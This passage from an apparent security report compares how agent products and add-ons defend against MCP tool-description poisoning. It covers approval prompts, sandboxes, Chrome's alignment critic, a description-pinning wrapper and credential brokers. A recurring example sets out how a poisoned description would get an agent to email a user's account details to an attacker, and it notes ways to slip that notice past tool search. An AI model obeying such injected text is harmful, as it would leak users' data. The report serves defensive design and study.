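Codex handles such calls by asking the user to approve them. It always asks before a call to an MCP tool labelled as destructive, and it can ask before calls to connected apps that are labelled as having side effects. A dishonest provider can leave those labels off, but in cross-tool poisoning the tool that does the damage usually comes from an honest provider, who would presumably label it correctly. The user would then see a request to send an email and would have to notice it was wrong.

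Users can also choose to have a second model, called Auto-review, answer these requests. It checks for actions that would steal data, search for credentials or cause destruction. Unlike Parallax's evaluator, it takes account of what the user authorised, and a high-risk action needs sufficient authorisation. If the review fails with an error, the action doesn't run. Auto-review checks only actions that already require approval.

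### One boundary around everything

Users can also run all of Claude Code in an isolated environment. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* compares several ways to do this, including a container, a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) and a beta tool that applies the shell sandbox's restrictions to the entire process. MCP servers and hooks then run under the same restrictions as shell commands. Anthropic recommends this kind of isolation for anyone who lets the agent work without asking permission.

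This protects the rest of the computer much better than the shell sandbox does. But the part that talks to the model and the part that runs tools are both inside the boundary with nothing between them, so it isn't the division that OpenSSH uses.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, explains that Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, first ran entirely inside a virtual machine on the user's computer. The agent could reach only the folders the user had shared, and the user's credentials stayed outside the virtual machine. Anthropic later moved the agent loop, which corresponds to the harness, and local MCP servers out of it, leaving only code execution inside.

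Cowork separates the agent loop from the code that the model writes. But the arrangement is almost the reverse of OpenSSH's, because the agent loop, which reads the untrusted text, runs outside the restricted virtual machine. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still limits which files and network resources the executed code can reach. This is reasonable for code, but those limits no longer apply to local MCP servers, which Anthropic treats like any other software the user chooses to install.

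OpenAI's Agents API, a service for developers who build their own agents, divides the work differently. An executor runs in the developer's environment with a key that only lets it connect that environment, while the developer's application holds the keys for running sessions and the model. This separation of privileges keeps the more powerful keys away from the place where the agent's code runs, but it doesn't protect the planner from a poisoned tool description.

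### Descriptions that load on demand

Claude Code keeps some tool descriptions out of the model's context by default, using a feature that Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to tools via MCP* calls tool search. At the start of a session, the model receives only tool names and each server's instructions, a short text about the server as a whole. When the model needs a tool, it searches for one, and the full description loads then. GitHub offers a similar feature in the command-line version of Copilot.

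In the account-backup example, the backup tool's description might never load when a user asks for a transfer, and the false notice would then have no effect. But the provider also writes the server instructions, which do load at the start, so an attacker could put the notice there. Claude Code shortens instructions and descriptions to 2 kilobytes each, which still leaves room for several paragraphs. An attacker might also write a description that turns up in searches for payment tools.

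Anthropic presents tool search as a way to save context space, not as a security measure. The same model that requests privileged actions also reads whatever the search returns.

Organisations have further controls over connectors, the tools that users link to their Claude accounts. If an administrator blocks a connector's tool, Claude Code removes the tool and its description before the model sees them. An administrator can also require approval for every call to a particular tool, and in most sessions Claude Code then asks even when the user has chosen to skip permission prompts. With this rule on the email tool, a person would at least be asked to approve the call before the theft happened, but only if an administrator had thought to set the rule beforehand.

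### Chrome's critic

Chrome comes closest to an exception. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) described the design in December 2025, shortly before Google introduced the agent. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) describes the design's central component as part of auto browse, the feature that carries out tasks on websites.

The planner, a Gemini model, reads web pages and decides what to do next. Google trains it on known attacks and marks page content so that the model gives it less weight than the user's instructions, but Parker accepts that it remains vulnerable to prompt injection. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, therefore checks every proposed action:

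1. The planner proposes an action, such as adding a shirt to a shopping cart.
2. The critic receives information about the action, but no unfiltered page content, and judges whether the action serves the user's goal.
3. If the critic approves, the browser carries out the action.
4. If it doesn't, the planner receives feedback and tries again. After repeated failures, the planner can hand control back to the user.

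Parker says the Dual LLM pattern and CaMeL partly inspired the design. Unlike in those two, the model that chooses actions reads untrusted text, and the protected model can only approve or reject those actions. The design is closer to Tool-Guard's alignment check, and it probably suits a browser better, because an agent that shops or fills in forms has to read the page to know what to do next.

Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use. A gating function, which likewise doesn't read web content, decides which sites are relevant to the task. The full design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. Chrome doesn't show the planner content from any other site, even when it is embedded in a page the planner can read. Parker says the first version used a single list of sites the agent could both read and act on.

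The agent also asks the user before it visits banking or medical sites, signs in with a saved password, makes a payment or sends a message. The model has no direct access to the saved passwords.

If Chrome's agent read the false notice from the account-backup example, the critic would have a good chance of stopping the theft, because it would compare the user's request to transfer $5,000 between two accounts with the agent's attempt to email an unfamiliar address. It might also catch a transfer to the wrong account. These are inferences from the design, because neither Parker nor Berschadski gives an attack success rate or the share of legitimate actions that the critic rejects.

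Both accounts are mainly about hostile web pages. Parker mentions that the planner may also use the results of tool calls, and that Chrome sorts those calls into reading and writing and checks whether they suit the task. He doesn't discuss who writes the tools' descriptions. This hardly matters as long as Google writes them all, but it would matter more for tools that web pages offer through WebMCP, because the site's owner writes those descriptions. The planner would presumably read them, and if the information about an action included the tool's description, the critic would read the attacker's text too.

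Chrome therefore meets part of the test. By default, it puts a protected check between the planner and its actions, but the planner still reads untrusted text. Neither account specifies whether the software around the planner runs in its own process.

### A wrapper that withholds descriptions

Users of other agents can add some of the missing parts themselves. The add-on that comes closest to keeping untrusted descriptions from the planner is mcp-context-protector, which Trail of Bits introduced in July 2025 (*We built the security layer MCP always needed*) and still offered in July 2026 (*Model Context Protocol*).

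The wrapper sits between the agent and one MCP server. It looks like an ordinary server to the agent, so it works with any agent that supports MCP. When the user first connects the server, the wrapper forwards none of the server's tool descriptions and blocks all of its tools. The user opens a separate command-line program, reads the server's instructions and the descriptions of its tools and their arguments, and approves them. The wrapper then pins the approved text. It withholds any tool whose description changes, and blocks the whole server if the server's instructions change.

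The review screen shows terminal control codes, which prevents one of the tricks Trail of Bits found for hiding text in Claude Code. The user can also request a check from a model trained to detect prompt injection.

In the account-backup example, the user would see the false notice before the planner did. This is better than approving a call when nothing on the screen shows what caused it. But the notice looks like a security procedure, and a user who believed it would approve it.

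Trail of Bits names two limitations of the wrapper. It doesn't receive the conversation, so it can't judge whether a call fits what the user asked for. And, as with pinning generally, users tire of reviewing frequent changes, so the company suggests that organisations have security engineers review them centrally.

A practitioner's blog post with the same title, mbgsec's *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025), adds two practical objections. Developers have to set up their tools through the wrapper, so they can't use the tool stores built into products such as Claude and ChatGPT. Chaining several such gateways is also impractical, so developers will probably choose a single gateway that also offers logging and caching. mbgsec expects general gateways with security features to do better than gateways built only for security, as happened with earlier gateways for web services.

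### Credential brokers

A credential broker is less inconvenient. The agent requests an action by name, and a separate process fetches the password or key from a store, uses it and returns only the result, so the secret never enters the model's context. SC Media lists several tools that work this way, including the open-source Agent Vault.

Some products have this separation built in. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, a proxy outside the virtual machine holds the user's GitHub token and issues credentials with narrower rights for use inside the machine. Chrome handles saved passwords on the same principle.

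If a broker still lets the agent decide where each request goes, a compromised agent could have the broker send the secret to an attacker. SC Media therefore recommends a stricter version, in which the broker builds the request to a fixed format and contacts only approved addresses, and the agent can choose only the tool and its arguments. SC Media found no single project that offers all of this.

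Even the strict version protects only the credential and doesn't stop the agent from misusing it. In the account-backup example, the false notice contains an instruction to send an email, and the recipient is one of the arguments that the agent may choose. The broker would log in correctly and send the account details to the attacker without exposing the email password.

### NVIDIA's sandboxing guidance

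NVIDIA's security testers have published advice for companies that use coding agents. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats three controls as mandatory:

- Block network access except to approved addresses.
- Block the agent from writing files outside its workspace.
- Block it from changing its own configuration files, wherever they are.

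The rule about configuration files is the most relevant to tool poisoning. These files list the MCP servers that the agent connects to, so an attacker who gets the agent to change them might add a server whose descriptions load in every later session. NVIDIA wants this rule to apply even if the user approves the change.

NVIDIA also recommends sandboxing the entire code editor and everything it starts, including MCP servers, and running these under separate user identities where possible. This would remove the full user access that Claude Code gives local servers. NVIDIA recommends enforcing the limits through the operating system because a harness can inspect a command before it starts but can't monitor what the command then does.

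None of this changes what the planner reads. NVIDIA lists malicious MCP responses as a source of prompt injection, and its advice is about limiting the damage after the model has followed an injected instruction.

### Reasons that developers give

None of these documents explains why a maker decided against the Dual LLM pattern, CaMeL or a separate process for the planner, though they do give reasons for related decisions.

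Anthropic moved Cowork's agent loop out of the virtual machine for reliability. When the loop ran inside, the whole product stopped working if the virtual machine failed to start. An agent outside can still answer the user and help find the fault. Local MCP servers had been harder to audit inside the virtual machine and tended to break when Anthropic updated it. Some had to run outside anyway because they needed to reach other programs on the computer, such as databases.

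Google says it is concerned about friction. Parker writes that it is hard to get the balance right before seeing how users' tasks interact with the restrictions, so Chrome began with the simpler list of sites.

Trail of Bits chose a wrapper partly because the alternatives need many parties to cooperate. One proposal, the Extended Tool Definition Interface, would have providers sign their tool descriptions. Agent developers and server developers would both have to change how they work, and someone would have to manage the signing keys.

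Another stated problem is that changing the tool list during a conversation can be expensive. Model providers store the processed beginning of a prompt, including the tool list, so they can reuse it for the next request. According to the Model Context Protocol's guidance for client developers, adding or removing a tool discards that stored work, and processing the prompt again can cost more than keeping the removed descriptions would have. Tool-Guard changes its lists whenever an action fails a check, so it would presumably have this problem, although Shi and colleagues don't discuss it.

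The framework maintainers who rejected Shaikh and Montaruli's reports gave a different kind of reason, which was that checking descriptions is somebody else's job.

### Reasons that remain inference

Lost utility is probably the main obstacle to keeping untrusted text from the planner. Five of the seven products are mainly coding tools, and a coding agent constantly has to read something before deciding on its next step. A company selling a coding agent would find it hard to persuade customers who have never seen an attack to accept utility losses like those measured for CaMeL and for Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing agent.

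Delay seems a weaker explanation. Users would notice the delays measured for IsolateGPT and Tool-Guard, but Google and OpenAI shipped Chrome's critic and Codex's Auto-review, which also need additional model calls. Makers apparently accept some delay for a check that doesn't restrict what the planner can read.

The engineering work can't explain everything either, since one developer built OpenParallax, which runs the model in its own process, and a large company could surely do the same. The makers may see little benefit in separation because, by Fokou's own account, it adds the least protection against attacks like tool poisoning.

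The way MCP delivers descriptions is harder to fix. They reach the host as ordinary text, with nothing to distinguish statements of what a tool does from attempts to influence the model. Products also rely on that influence. Anthropic advises server developers to explain in their instructions when Claude should search for their tools. A harness that withheld this text from the planner would make honest tools harder to find.

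Sandboxing spreads more easily than separating the planner from tool descriptions, because users notice its benefit. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent, and OpenAI also presents its sandbox as a way to interrupt people less often. Even when separating the planner works, users notice only the tasks that the agent can no longer do.

Demand may also be low because the damage so far has been limited. SC Media notes that the best-known cases of prompt injection are still research demonstrations and that no large company has suffered a widely known disaster. It also cites a Google study of public web pages, which found 32 per cent more malicious attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025. Chrome's defences apply to such pages, and the figure does not measure how many published tool descriptions are hostile.
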